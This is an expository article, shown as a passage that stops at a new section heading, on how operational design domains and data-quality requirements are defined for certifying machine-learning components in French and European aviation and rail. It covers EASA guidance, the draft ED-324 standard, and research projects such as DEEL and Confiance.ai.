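# Operating domains and data-quality requirements in French machine-learning certification

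## What certification asks of a learned component, and who in France worked on it

Certification requires the maker of an aircraft, a train or another safety-critical product to show, usually to an outside authority, that the product is acceptably safe for its declared use. For software, this has long meant writing down what a program must do and demonstrating that the finished program does it. A component built by machine learning does not fit this scheme, because its behaviour comes from examples. From about 2019, a group of French companies and research institutes, including Airbus, Thales and the railway operator SNCF, worked on a substitute. It combines a written statement of the conditions in which the component must work with evidence that the training and test data cover those conditions. Two perception tasks recur in this work: finding a runway in images from a landing aircraft,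 and reading railway signals in images of the track ahead.

### Requirements, code and tests

To get an aeroplane's systems approved, engineers first list the ways each function can fail and grade each failure by its consequence as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade sets a development assurance level (DAL), from D for minor to A for catastrophic, which determines how much evidence the applicant, the company seeking approval, must produce. Systems, software and electronic hardware each have their own standard. The standard for airborne software has the same content in Europe, where it is called ED-12C, and in the United States, where it is called DO-178C. Railways use EN 50128 for a comparable purpose.

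Under ED-12C, engineers refine the system's needs into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements precise enough to code from directly. They must be able to trace all code back to the requirements, and each requirement to code and tests. For a landing-gear alert, for example, a requirement might state that a horn sounds within one second when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its gear up. A programmer turns this into a comparison, and a tester tries 499, 500 and 501 feet, with the gear up and with it down. The team then measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At DAL C the tests must cover every statement, and at DAL A they must also cover every condition that can independently change a decision. Code that no requirements-based test reaches suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a behaviour that nobody wanted.

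### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Nobody can write the low-level requirements for "find the runway", because runways differ in width, paint, surface and surroundings, and no list of pixel patterns captures them all. Instead, the developer collects images in which people or software have marked the runway, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a general function, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the marks. The trained function may have millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

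Coverage also stops being a meaningful measure. The program that executes a neural network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and a single image runs nearly all of it, so one test gives close to full coverage but checks almost nothing about the learned parameters. Boundary testing doesn't work well either, because nobody knows in advance where a network's answer changes. Ordinary software can't be tested exhaustively, but its testers know that something changes at 500 feet and can treat 2,000 and 3,000 feet as equivalent. A greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 2.4 million different values, and no specification sorts them into classes within which the network is guaranteed to behave the same way.

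Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) highlight two differences from classical software in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from Toulouse: data rather than instructions determine the behaviour, and learning is fundamentally stochastic. Learning is stochastic because the dataset is a sample and training usually involves random choices, but once its parameters are fixed, a network will normally return the same output for the same input.

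The white paper also splits the gap between the ideal function $f$ and the function obtained into three errors. Nobody knows $f$ exactly. The developer chooses a family of candidates $h_\theta$, such as all networks of a certain shape, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters.

- The best member of the family, $h_{\theta^*}$, still misses $f$ by an *approximation error*, which depends on the choice of family.
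- Training uses a finite dataset. The member that is optimal for that dataset, $h_{\hat\theta}$, differs from $h_{\theta^*}$ by the *estimation* or *generalisation error*, which depends on the choice of data.
- The search may stop short of $h_{\hat\theta}$ and deliver some other function $h_{\theta'}$, which adds an *optimisation error*.

Data-quality requirements act on the second of these. If a training set lacks images of wet runways at dusk, the resulting function may fit every image in the set and still fail on such a runway, and inspecting the code would not reveal the omission.

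In its concept paper of March 2024, a guidance document on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, kept the older method, requirements-based development assurance, for the system as a whole and proposed *learning assurance* for the layers shaped by learning. Learning assurance covers the planned and systematic activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it generalises to new data and remains robust. The reference to a level of performance departs from the older method, because a programmer can correct the gear alert until no known fault remains, whereas a runway detector will keep some rate of error, which the safety assessment has to tolerate. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983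 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the industry standard now in preparation, more bluntly equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of error.

### The domain, the constituent and the model

A performance claim means little without the conditions in which it holds. For example, a detector that finds 99 runways in 100 may do so only in clear weather. The starting point is the *intended function*, the task that the system has to perform for its user. For the runway detector, this might be locating the corners of the runway in the forward camera image during final approach. The *operational domain* (OD) comprises all the foreseeable conditions, including abnormal and emergency ones, in which the whole product must perform its functions. Aircraft makers have always had to identify operating and environmental conditions, for instance under the EU certification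 specification for large aeroplanes. According to EASA, they did this too informally for systems that learn, so the agency gave the practice a name and a format.

The *ML constituent*, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, is the level below the system. It groups one or more learned models with the conventional processing before and after them, and it supports one function of a subsystem. In the runway example, it might contain the routine that crops and rescales the camera image, the network, and a filter that rejects impossible shapes. The draft industry standard allows a constituent to contain several software or hardware items or to be only part of one item. The *ML model* is the trained function alone, a mapping from inputs to outputs with parameters fixed in training. Its domain may be narrower than the constituent's. For example, if the pre-processing evens out the brightness of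 the images, the network's inputs vary less in brightness than the camera's images do.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the part of the operational domain allocated to one layer of the design, here mostly the AI/ML constituent. The term comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses it for the conditions in which an automated driving system or one of its features can function, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. EASA adapted the definition from the 2021 edition. It applied the ODD to the AI/ML constituent, several levels below the vehicle, and used a separate term for the conditions of the system. It also made the ODD more numerical by requiring applicants to give each parameter a range and a distribution, and to record dependencies, such as when one parameter's permitted range varies with another's value.

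The distribution makes the definition usable for checking data. With only a range for the sun's elevation, from 0 to 90 degrees, a dataset with a single sunset image would be acceptable, whereas a distribution specifies how the images should be spread over that range. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its approach with that of self-driving car developers, who build their ODDs from scenarios, such as another car cutting in. The paper starts from the data, and describes the dimensions along which each parameter varies and the categories of data that the component can meet in operation. EASA's scheme still uses scenarios, but at a higher level, in the *concept of operations*, which describes how people will use the system.

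### The W-shaped lifecycle

Conventional aviation development follows a V-shaped process. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes up through tests, back to the requirements. EASA extended the V into a W. On the first descent, the team sets the requirements for the constituent, prepares the data and trains the model. On the first climb, it verifies the trained model. It then converts that model into an *inference model*, the version adapted to the onboard computer. The second climb covers verification of the inference model, an independent check of the data and learning, and a return to the original requirements. The W adds a second loop because conversion, for example to lower-precision arithmetic, can change the model's outputs. A dotted line across the diagram separates traditional development assurance, above, from learning assurance, below. The parts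 without machine learning go through their own V in parallel.

The applicant defines the operational domain before anyone collects images. EASA expects this definition to be part of the concept of operations and to include degraded situations in which the system does not perform as expected. At the constituent level, the applicant lists the parameters of the constituent's ODD and traces each to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one. Some parameters, such as brightness, contrast and the blur caused by a vibrating camera, have no counterpart because they are properties of the image, and they become part of the domain only at this level.

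The team defines data-quality requirements in parallel. These cover, among other things, the accuracy and origin of the data, the annotations, the independence of the training, validation and test sets, and the completeness and representativeness of each set. The team selects sources and collects data in accordance with the ODD, labels and prepares the data, and verifies the finished sets against both the requirements and the ODD. The requirements for the constituent must also include monitoring of the ODD in operation and detection of inputs unlike the training data. The same list of parameters therefore determines what the team collects, what it tests and what is monitored in flight, so a parameter missing from the list is missing from all three. EASA accordingly treats a correct and complete ODD as a prerequisite for datasets of adequate quality.

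EASA anticipates that applicants will have subject-matter experts check whether the list is complete by examining the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies. This is a weaker check than the coverage measurement of ED-12C, which reveals code that no requirement explains, because there is no similar way to find what is missing from a list of weather and lighting parameters.

The order of work is also less linear than the W suggests. EASA allows applicants to limit the ODD to the part of the operational domain where the model performs well enough, and to use performance results to decide when to stop refining it. The ODD then depends partly on the results of training. This is acceptable provided that the pilot or another function covers the region left out and the safety assessment takes account of the change, which is why EASA requires applicants to pass on requirements that arise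 during learning.

The concept paper refers developers to future industry standards for how to find the parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, still treats how to derive the ODD from the concept of operations and the operational domain as an open question, and proposes its own procedure. By then, French groups had been working on the same problem for several years.

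### DEEL and Confiance.ai

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) was the earliest French effort to have a lasting influence. Two Toulouse institutes, the technology research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the AI institute ANITI, set it up with two Montreal partners, IVADO and CRIAQ. Its team of about 60 people was split between Toulouse and Québec. Its certification workgroup had members from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental and SNCF, as well as the French defence procurement agency DGA and the aerospace research centre ONERA. Mathematicians and data scientists from the project joined the meetings, and the workgroup considered having them at the same site the main difference between it and similar initiatives.

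The workgroup finished a first version of its white paper in June 2020 and published the revised version in March 2021. Delseny and colleagues considered only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, but they included systems of every criticality level. They identified seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. Specifiability concerns whether anyone can state what the component must do and under which conditions, and representativeness concerns whether the data match that statement. In 2021 both counted as unsolved problems for aircraft, railways and cars.

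The white paper quickly reached the regulator, EASA. Guillaume Soudain of EASA helped review its second version, and he is also the named author of the agency's 2024 concept paper, which cites the white paper as a reference on sampling methods and as an example of good practice for data-quality requirements.

Confiance.ai, a larger programme with a wider remit, followed in 2021. It was funded by the state investment plan France 2030. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists thirteen founding members: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, Valeo, the research bodies CEA and Inria, and the institutes IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. Nearly fifty organisations eventually took part. On 7 March 2024 the members presented an end-to-end engineering method, which includes a procedure for defining the operating domain, and a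 catalogue of software components, many of them open source. The components fall into nine groups, one of which is for managing data throughout its life cycle.

The members tried the method on their own industrial cases. Renault used it to evaluate a system that inspects welds on vehicle frames, which quality managers had been reluctant to install, and Thales applied it to object detection in aerial images. Air Liquide's case does not involve an airborne system, but it is relevant to the question of domains. The company counts gas bottles automatically from images, and night, rain and snow caused errors. Its engineers removed droplets and snowflakes from the images and converted night scenes to day scenes before passing them to the counting model. According to the programme, precision rose above 98 per cent with no further training of the model. In the vocabulary above, the engineers enlarged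 the constituent's domain without changing the model's. Part of the proof must then cover the converter, which must not add or delete a bottle.

The programme was due to end in late 2024. The partners planned to follow it with a foundation with international members that would maintain the method and the components, gather user feedback and spread the results.

### The standard and the rules in December 2026

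Methods from a research programme are not binding, but in aviation they gain force when they become part of a recognised standard and a regulator accepts that standard as a means of compliance. The relevant standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States because two committees write it together: working group WG-114 of EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, and committee G-34 of the engineering body SAE International. The joint committee dates from 2019. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page names two chairs of WG-114, both from French industry: Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales, who wrote the data-centric account of the ODD. Some members of the DEEL workgroup also belonged to WG-114.

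The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024. According to SAE International & EUROCAE, a first SAE ballot on ED-324 closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to outside readers from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but the standard was not published that month. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and describes it as the first international standard on the development and certification of AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

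In early December 2026, ED-324 was still a draft, with a new target date of 31 December and a committee meeting set for 7 December. Its title had narrowed from products "implementing AI" to systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning". EUROCAE doesn't expect the supporting information and the use-case document until June 2027, so even if the standard appears on time, its first users will have to apply it without the committee's worked examples for some months.

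The first issue of ED-324 is deliberately limited to supervised learning with models that no longer change in service, at DAL C or below. According to EUROCAE's summary (2026) of its April 2026 symposium, a panel with speakers from Airbus, Thales and EASA agreed that ED-324 accommodates the adaptive and data-driven nature of AI. "Data-driven" is fair, but the 2025 draft excludes adaptive models.

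EASA's 2024 concept paper sets the same limit for aircraft. The agency will at first accept no constituent that contains items at DAL A or B. The two texts differ on ground systems for air traffic management, which have their own scales of assurance levels. The draft standard extends to AL 3 and SWAL 2, both of which the concept paper excludes. The DAL C limit keeps a component such as the runway detector out of any role in which its failure alone could cause a crash. The 2021 white paper addressed a harder case than either body has so far agreed to approve.

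EASA has worked on both guidance and rulemaking. Its 2024 concept paper is non-binding guidance, though EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. The agency also managed a research project, MLEAP, to look for concrete means of compliance with the paper. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a successor, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. The new text adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

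Rulemaking began in earnest on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in which EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice is generic, but *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and incorporate the framework into the regulations for individual aviation domains. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first notice, still as a proposal, and the June draft of the concept paper among its recent work, but did not list a second notice.

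In December 2026, an applicant with a learned runway detector therefore has a guidance document, a draft standard and a proposed rule to work from, and must settle the means of compliance with EASA for each project. Under all three texts, the evidence must include the domain and the data. The applicant still depends largely on methods from industry and research to turn a runway approach into a list of parameters with ranges.

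## Defining the operating domain and allocating it to the model

Aircraft engineers already divide a product's requirements among systems, subsystems and components. With a learned component, they have to carry the operating conditions further down, to a trained function whose limits depend partly on the available data. They also have to state those conditions precisely enough to tell whether a given data point falls within them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* sets out how to do both. Its authors are Fateh Kaakai of Thales, Emmanuelle Escorihuela of Airbus, Ganesh Pai of KBR and NASA's Ames Research Center, and Sridhar Adibhatla of Rockdale Systems. The paper came out of the joint committee's work on ED-324, and the authors intended its terms for that standard.

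### From a list of parameters to a region

The team first lists the parameters. *Environmental parameters* describe conditions outside the product, such as air temperature, pressure, wind, snow and dust. Kaakai and colleagues also include brightness, contrast and blur when the system relies on an optical sensor. *Operational parameters* describe the product in use, such as its altitude, pitch, roll and Mach number, which is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. *System-health parameters* specify whether the function must work only when everything is in order, or also with a worn part, a faulty sensor or a damaged control surface. System health is easy to overlook for a camera-based function, but unless the team specifies that the runway detector must cope with a scratched lens, nobody will collect images through one.

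Each parameter then gets a range of admissible values and, where relevant, a distribution of how often the values occur over some period. The $n$ ranges define a box in $n$ dimensions, but the domain is often only part of that box because the parameters constrain each other. For example, a *flight envelope* is the set of altitudes and Mach numbers at which an aircraft type must operate properly. The envelope in the paper is an irregular hexagon, and a rectangle with the same extremes would include combinations of speed and altitude that the aircraft has to avoid.

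Engineers usually write domains as tables, which handle dependencies between parameters badly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, gives each attribute a row with its range, unit, distribution and source. The paper acknowledges that this format can't express conditions involving several parameters or the order of events, so it describes only the union of all the permitted ranges. That union includes combinations that never occur, and a team that measures coverage against it will look for data on them.

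In the German worked example, the distribution column is blank except for parameters with a single value, because the authors expect to fill in the rest from the data they collect. This is understandable, since nobody knows exactly how often two aircraft will meet at a given angle. But a distribution copied from a dataset can't be used to check whether that dataset has the right distribution. That check requires an independent source, such as traffic records or weather statistics.

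### Passing the domain down

Engineers allocate the domain by following the established practice for requirements, and they refine each layer's part as they learn more about the architecture and the hardware. Lower layers usually have smaller domains. But according to Kaakai and colleagues, the domain of a constituent or model may equal the system's, cover only part of it to keep the design feasible, or extend beyond it for robustness. A model trained somewhat beyond the limits of the system's domain is less likely to fail at those limits.

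The German framework works through a full allocation for PYCASX, a research program modelled on the ACAS X family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in tables too large to store easily on certified avionics, and PYCASX compresses these tables with neural networks. The whole system's operating domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, climb and descent rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute, every latitude and longitude, and other aeroplanes that broadcast their position. It excludes adverse weather, terrain and structures.

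One of the two constituents advises only on climbing and descending. Allocating the system's domain to it meant asking, for each attribute, whether it matters to that function and whether it is a physical range or something that shapes how the data are distributed. Latitude and longitude were dropped. Absolute altitude was replaced by a relative altitude of −10,000 to +10,000 feet, because only the difference in height between the two aircraft matters. That limit follows from values already in the table. If each aircraft moves vertically towards the other at 5,000 feet per minute, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest warning time in the domain. Flight rules were kept because they affect how aircraft behave and therefore which encounters are common.

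The paper then adds parameters that arise only at the constituent's level and sets two of them by assumption. GPS error is zero, and the pilot's reaction time is zero, as in earlier research on the same networks. Read literally, a reaction time of zero excludes every human pilot, so an applicant would have to widen that entry before the domain described real operations. The table does list the assumption, so a reviewer can see it.

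MLEAP, the research project managed by EASA, had earlier defined a domain for the same collision-avoidance task with six parameters. The German team counts 16 in its domain for horizontal advice (its table has 18 rows, seven of them constants). They argue that MLEAP's list is insufficient because it omits the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the dataset, and how fast the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. Even the shared parameters differ in range. MLEAP's domain extends to 101 seconds before loss of separation and a distance of 185,318 feet, compared with 60 seconds and 122,000 feet in the German domain. Two competent teams thus defined quite different domains for a well-studied function that takes only a handful of numbers as input, and a function that takes images leaves far more room for disagreement.

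### Six categories of data

Once a domain has a boundary, every data point has a position relative to it. Kaakai and colleagues define six categories:

- *Nominal* data lie in the interior of the domain's distribution and are correct with respect to the requirements.
- *Outliers* lie outside the domain.
- An *edge case* lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at a valid extreme.
- A *corner case* has "at least one" parameter at its extreme. It is *feasible* if it belongs to the intended function, and then lies at a vertex of the domain. Otherwise it is *infeasible* and counts as an outlier.
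- *Inliers* are faulty points that an error in data management, such as a wrong unit, has placed in the interior, where they look nominal.
- *Novelties* lie inside the domain as written, but would have been outliers if the description had included at least one more parameter.

As worded in the preprint, the definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its extreme, which can't be quite what was intended. It would make every edge case a corner case too, yet the paper treats the categories as disjoint for any one layer. The paper's discussion of infeasible corner cases refers to two or more parameters at their extremes simultaneously, and the flight example works only on that reading. Even then, not every corner case is a vertex of the box formed by the parameter ranges. With two parameters, a point with both at their extremes is a vertex, but with three, a point with only two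 at their extremes lies along an edge.

The definition affects how much testing a corner-case requirement involves. If a corner case needs only "at least one" parameter at an extreme, a team could meet the requirement with points from the middle of each side of the box and never test two extremes together. If a corner case means a vertex, a box with 16 varying parameters has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, of them. An applicant should therefore state its definition before reporting any coverage of corner cases.

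The paper also sorts data by which layer has to deal with them. *In-sample* data are those that developers used during learning and that the model may meet again in operation. They include the test set, which statisticians would normally call out-of-sample. *Out-of-sample* data are those the model has to process in operation without having met them during learning. The two sets don't overlap, and together they make up the data in the model's domain:

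$$\text{In-model} = \text{In-sample} \cup \text{Out-of-sample}$$

*Out-of-model* data are points that the model should not process but that the constituent around it still has to handle, perhaps by filtering them out. Adding them gives everything in the constituent's domain:

$$\text{In-constituent} = \text{In-model} \cup \text{Out-of-model}$$

Data beyond the constituent's boundary are *out-of-constituent*, and the surrounding subsystem is responsible for them. "Out of the model's domain" therefore refers here only to data between the model's boundary and the constituent's, all of which conventional software must handle.

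Engineers cross the categories with the sets to form a grid. For each cell, they work out what could go wrong, what requirement follows, and whether to address it in the learning process or in the architecture. For instance, the training data must contain no outliers, inliers or novelties, because the intended function excludes them.

### The take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a learned function for take-off. The system's domain is the whole flight envelope. The engineers allocate the low, slow part of it to the constituent: Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The negative altitudes allow for airports below sea level. The developers then find too few records of take-offs from such airports to train on, so they raise the minimum altitude of the model's domain to 0 feet and keep the same speed range. The constituent must still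 cover altitudes between −1,300 and 0 feet, but without using the model.

The upper speed limit is too low for some aircraft. Aeroplanes with a high maximum take-off weight, such as freighters, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that will become apparent once cargo aircraft fly with the function. If they missed it, the domain *as operated* extends to Mach 0.5, beyond the Mach 0.4 limit of the domain *as specified*.

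The category of a point depends on the layer, as the authors' examples show:

| Mach, altitude | For the model | For the constituent as specified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier, but a feasible corner case of the domain as operated |
| 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
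| 0.35, 2,000 ft (really 20,000 ft) | Inlier | Inlier |
| 0.3, 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Novelty | Novelty |

The point at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet satisfies both ranges but is infeasible, because an aircraft at a standstill has to be on the ground and no runway is that high. Ruling out such points requires knowledge of airports. The paper excludes them, so it draws the domain as an irregular pentagon rather than the rectangle its two ranges describe.

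The inlier was originally an outlier at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet, well above the take-off domain. A scaling error during data preparation changed its altitude to 2,000 feet, so it now falls among genuine take-off data and passes every range check. If it reaches the training set, the model may learn to give a control setting at 2,000 feet that is suited to 20,000 feet.

The novelty comes from a missing parameter, temperature, rather than a mistake in the data. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot distinguish an aircraft on a hot day from a slower one on a cold day. In the example, it responds at Mach 0.3 as it should at Mach 0.225. Without temperature, the input looks normal, and a monitor that checks only altitude and Mach number would accept it.

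These figures exaggerate the effect. The speed of sound varies with the square root of absolute temperature, so the absolute temperature would have to be almost 1.8 times as high for warmth alone to lower the Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225. At 14,000 feet, where the standard temperature is about −13 °C, that means roughly 190 °C. Air 30 degrees warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.28. Temperature does affect the Mach number, but the example doesn't show that leaving it out would matter in practice. Before adding the parameter, a team would need to measure how much its model's output changes over the plausible range of temperatures.

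The evidence for the whole scheme is similar. The envelope is notional, no model was trained for it, and the authors say that validation depends largely on the committee's consensus and eventual endorsement by regulators. In 2023 practitioners were applying the categories to collision avoidance, safe flight termination and aircraft spacing on approach. The categories give engineers a shared vocabulary for what lies inside and outside a domain, but they help much less with choosing altitude and Mach number in the first place, or with noticing that temperature is missing.

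### Where the parameters come from

One way to define an operating domain is to start from an existing taxonomy. For automated road transport in France, the PRISSMA project on the safety and security of autonomous mobility (April 2021 to April 2024) produced one. In *Operational Design Domain*, Hedhli and Jouve (2022) arranged it as a tree for automated passenger shuttles and delivery vehicles. The tree has six themes: physical infrastructure, scenery, environmental conditions, traffic, digital infrastructure and operational constraints. These divide into 28 branches, such as junctions or illumination, and then into individual attributes, most of which have proposed values or a scale.

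Three columns in the tree also show whether each attribute helps to describe what the vehicle can handle, what a particular route contains, or what a test scenario should include. Hedhli and Jouve call the vehicle's capability the ODD and the real conditions on the route the operational domain, whereas in aviation the operational domain is itself a specification. Their arrangement lets the operator make one safety check directly, by comparing the narrowest lane the vehicle can use, given in the ODD, with the width of each lane in the route description. The shared vocabulary also lets manufacturers, operators and authorities discuss the same attribute under the same name.

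The columns also show what the project left out of the ODD. Smoke, sand and dust appear only in the scenario column, because the project did not consider them relevant to the ODD "at this point". Low sun ahead, reflections and the headlights of passing vehicles are also limited to scenarios because they are transient. Fixed objects that block the view appear in the route and scenario columns but not in the ODD, since it seemed difficult to list all the types a vehicle might meet. These choices are sensible for describing a whole vehicle, but for a camera-based model they remove several of the conditions most likely to cause errors. A developer who copied only the ODD column into a data specification would have no instruction to collect images with glare.

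Omissions from the operating domain are less of a problem for road vehicles, because much of their safety case relies on scenarios. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, places the definition within a scenario-based demonstration of safety. The aviation scheme has no similar list of scenarios to cover what the domain omits.

A ready-made taxonomy for road vehicles is also of little use for ships or aeroplanes. Morayo Adedjouma of the research body CEA, who reviewed the PRISSMA taxonomy, later led work in Confiance.ai on a method for any industry. In *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems*, Adedjouma, Botella and colleagues (2024) argue that the concept's origin in the car industry has held back its use elsewhere, and that it lacks guidance from systems engineering on how to define a domain. They propose a definition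 that applies to any industry and a procedure that starts from the system and its risks and takes account of technology, environment, regulation and users' expectations. They apply the procedure to a maritime case.

The German framework adopts this method for both the system and the constituent, and describes it in three steps. In *initialisation*, the team drafts a list of attributes and values from the concept of operations and its scenarios. In *refinement*, it checks the draft against the scenarios, relevant standards and expert knowledge, and if this reveals a new condition, it also amends the scenarios. In *verification and validation*, it tests whether the domain contains every condition that the system's requirements call for and still agrees with the concept of operations.

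Starting from risk has the main advantage of giving a reason to include or omit each parameter. In the take-off example, an engineer would ask what happens if the air is hot, and would keep temperature if the answer were a dangerous control setting. A coverage check on altitude and Mach number would not show that temperature matters. The method was applied to ships in the original paper and to collision avoidance in the German one. Its weakness is that the team can only analyse hazards it has thought of. The analysis will miss a property of the images that the model relies on but no engineer regards as dangerous.

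Thales' white paper *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, which Kaakai co-wrote with five others, combines top-down and bottom-up work to reconcile the data with the intended function. Working top-down, engineers refine the part of the system's operational domain that they have allocated to the algorithm. Working bottom-up, they analyse the data, which can supply what experts overlook. At system level, Thales asks for a rigorous description of all foreseeable conditions, particularly rare events and combinations or sequences of conditions that could affect safety. The company admits that this disrupts the habits of AI researchers and engineers.

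The take-off example shows why the domain must be defined from both the requirements and the data. The requirements alone would have kept the floor at −1,300 feet, where the model has too little data to learn from. Data from passenger aircraft alone would have suggested a limit of Mach 0.4 and shown nothing about freighters. Comparing the two reveals conditions that are in the requirements but not in the data, or in the data but not in the requirements, and someone has to resolve each mismatch.

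### A domain drawn from data alone

Some researchers go further and define the domain from data, without an expert's list of limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of domains drawn by hand. Experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but the connections between parameters are "almost impossible to define beforehand" when they depend on something as complex as weather. Drawing the smallest convex shape around the data doesn't solve this, because the shape may enclose regions outside the domain.

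Their method places a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ on each recorded operating condition $x_i$. It equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into one measure of how far a new condition $x$ belongs to the domain:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The condition counts as inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. Developers set this threshold using held-out data and the share of valid points they are willing to exclude by mistake. If a point known to be outside scores too high, the algorithm narrows the functions nearest to it until its score drops. The same data always produce the same domain, regardless of their order, which makes the result easier to audit than a boundary learned by a neural network. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and on an aviation case.

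This method could have produced the hexagon that a table misses, but it can't establish that the data cover everything the product will meet. If the recorded take-offs came from passenger aircraft at airports above sea level, the method would place both freighters at Mach 0.45 and airports below sea level outside the domain, and every record would still fit the result. Someone also has to choose which parameters to record, so the method would not reveal that temperature was missing. The resulting domain describes where the model has evidence behind it, which may not be everywhere the product has to work.

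The German framework, which shares several authors with this work, is more cautious. It recommends exploring existing datasets to discover new attributes but not using them to generate the domain, because a dataset may not fully represent the real environment. It also describes it as unclear whether EASA would accept a domain specified from collected data, and assumes that the domain must come from higher-level requirements and functions. Until EASA says otherwise, it is safer for an applicant to set the boundary from the requirements and use the data to challenge it. Combining the two directions, as Thales does, fits that position. An applicant can also bring in the other approaches by using a taxonomy such as PRISSMA's for the first draft and a risk analysis to decide what to keep.

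### How a badly drawn domain shows itself

If a domain is too narrow, inputs that the function should have handled appear as outliers. The freighters, for example, would regularly appear in service records as valid take-offs beyond Mach 0.4. Kaakai and colleagues attribute such outliers to an error in the requirements, a deficiency in data collection or a lack of knowledge. They therefore want engineers to analyse outliers from service rather than simply discard them as bad inputs.

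Teams usually discover earlier that a domain is too wide, when they try to fill it with data and find empty regions. Some regions are empty because the conditions are real but rarely recorded, such as take-offs below sea level. The team then needs to collect more data or not use the model there. Others are empty because the conditions can't occur, such as an aircraft stationary at 15,000 feet, and these should be removed from the domain. The data look the same in both cases, so someone who knows the operation has to decide which applies.

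Missing parameters are harder to spot because every input looks acceptable. The best clue is an error that none of the listed parameters explains. If two records have the same altitude and Mach number but require different responses, either one record is wrong or the outcome depends on an unlisted parameter. Testers can look for such conflicts, and for groups of failures in the middle of the domain, where performance ought to be strongest. They will find them only if the missing parameter varies in the test data. If that parameter is temperature, for example, a dataset recorded entirely in cool weather will not reveal it.

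These faults come to light during testing, during validation of the domain or in service, and the work needed to repair them depends on both the fault and when it is found. Raising the speed limit from Mach 0.4 to 0.5 means collecting data for one additional strip and retraining. Adding temperature as a parameter means finding the temperature for every existing record, setting a range and a distribution for it, and checking coverage again in three dimensions instead of two. Old records with no logged temperature may no longer be usable as evidence.

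Widening the domain isn't always the right fix. The maker of the take-off function could keep the limit at Mach 0.4 and bar the function from cargo aircraft, which would require no new data. Flight records can show that cargo aircraft exceed the limit, but the maker decides whether the product is meant for them and writes that decision into the operational domain.

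## Finding the image properties that matter

In the take-off example, altitude and Mach number define the domain and are also the model's inputs, so an engineer can check an input against the domain directly. This isn't possible with a camera-based model, because its domain describes conditions in the world, such as the weather and the aircraft's distance from the runway, but its input is only a grid of pixel values. Engineers therefore have to work out how each condition changes the image and restate the domain in terms of image properties, as an *image-level domain*.

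French groups have published two methods for finding the image properties that matter. In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) traced the light from a railway signal to the camera and looked for anything that could alter the image on the way. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), from SNCF, Airbus, DGA, IRT Saint Exupéry and ONERA, started from the geometry of a landing and the features people use to recognise a runway. Cyril Cappi and Laurent Gardes of SNCF worked on both papers.

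### The landing cone

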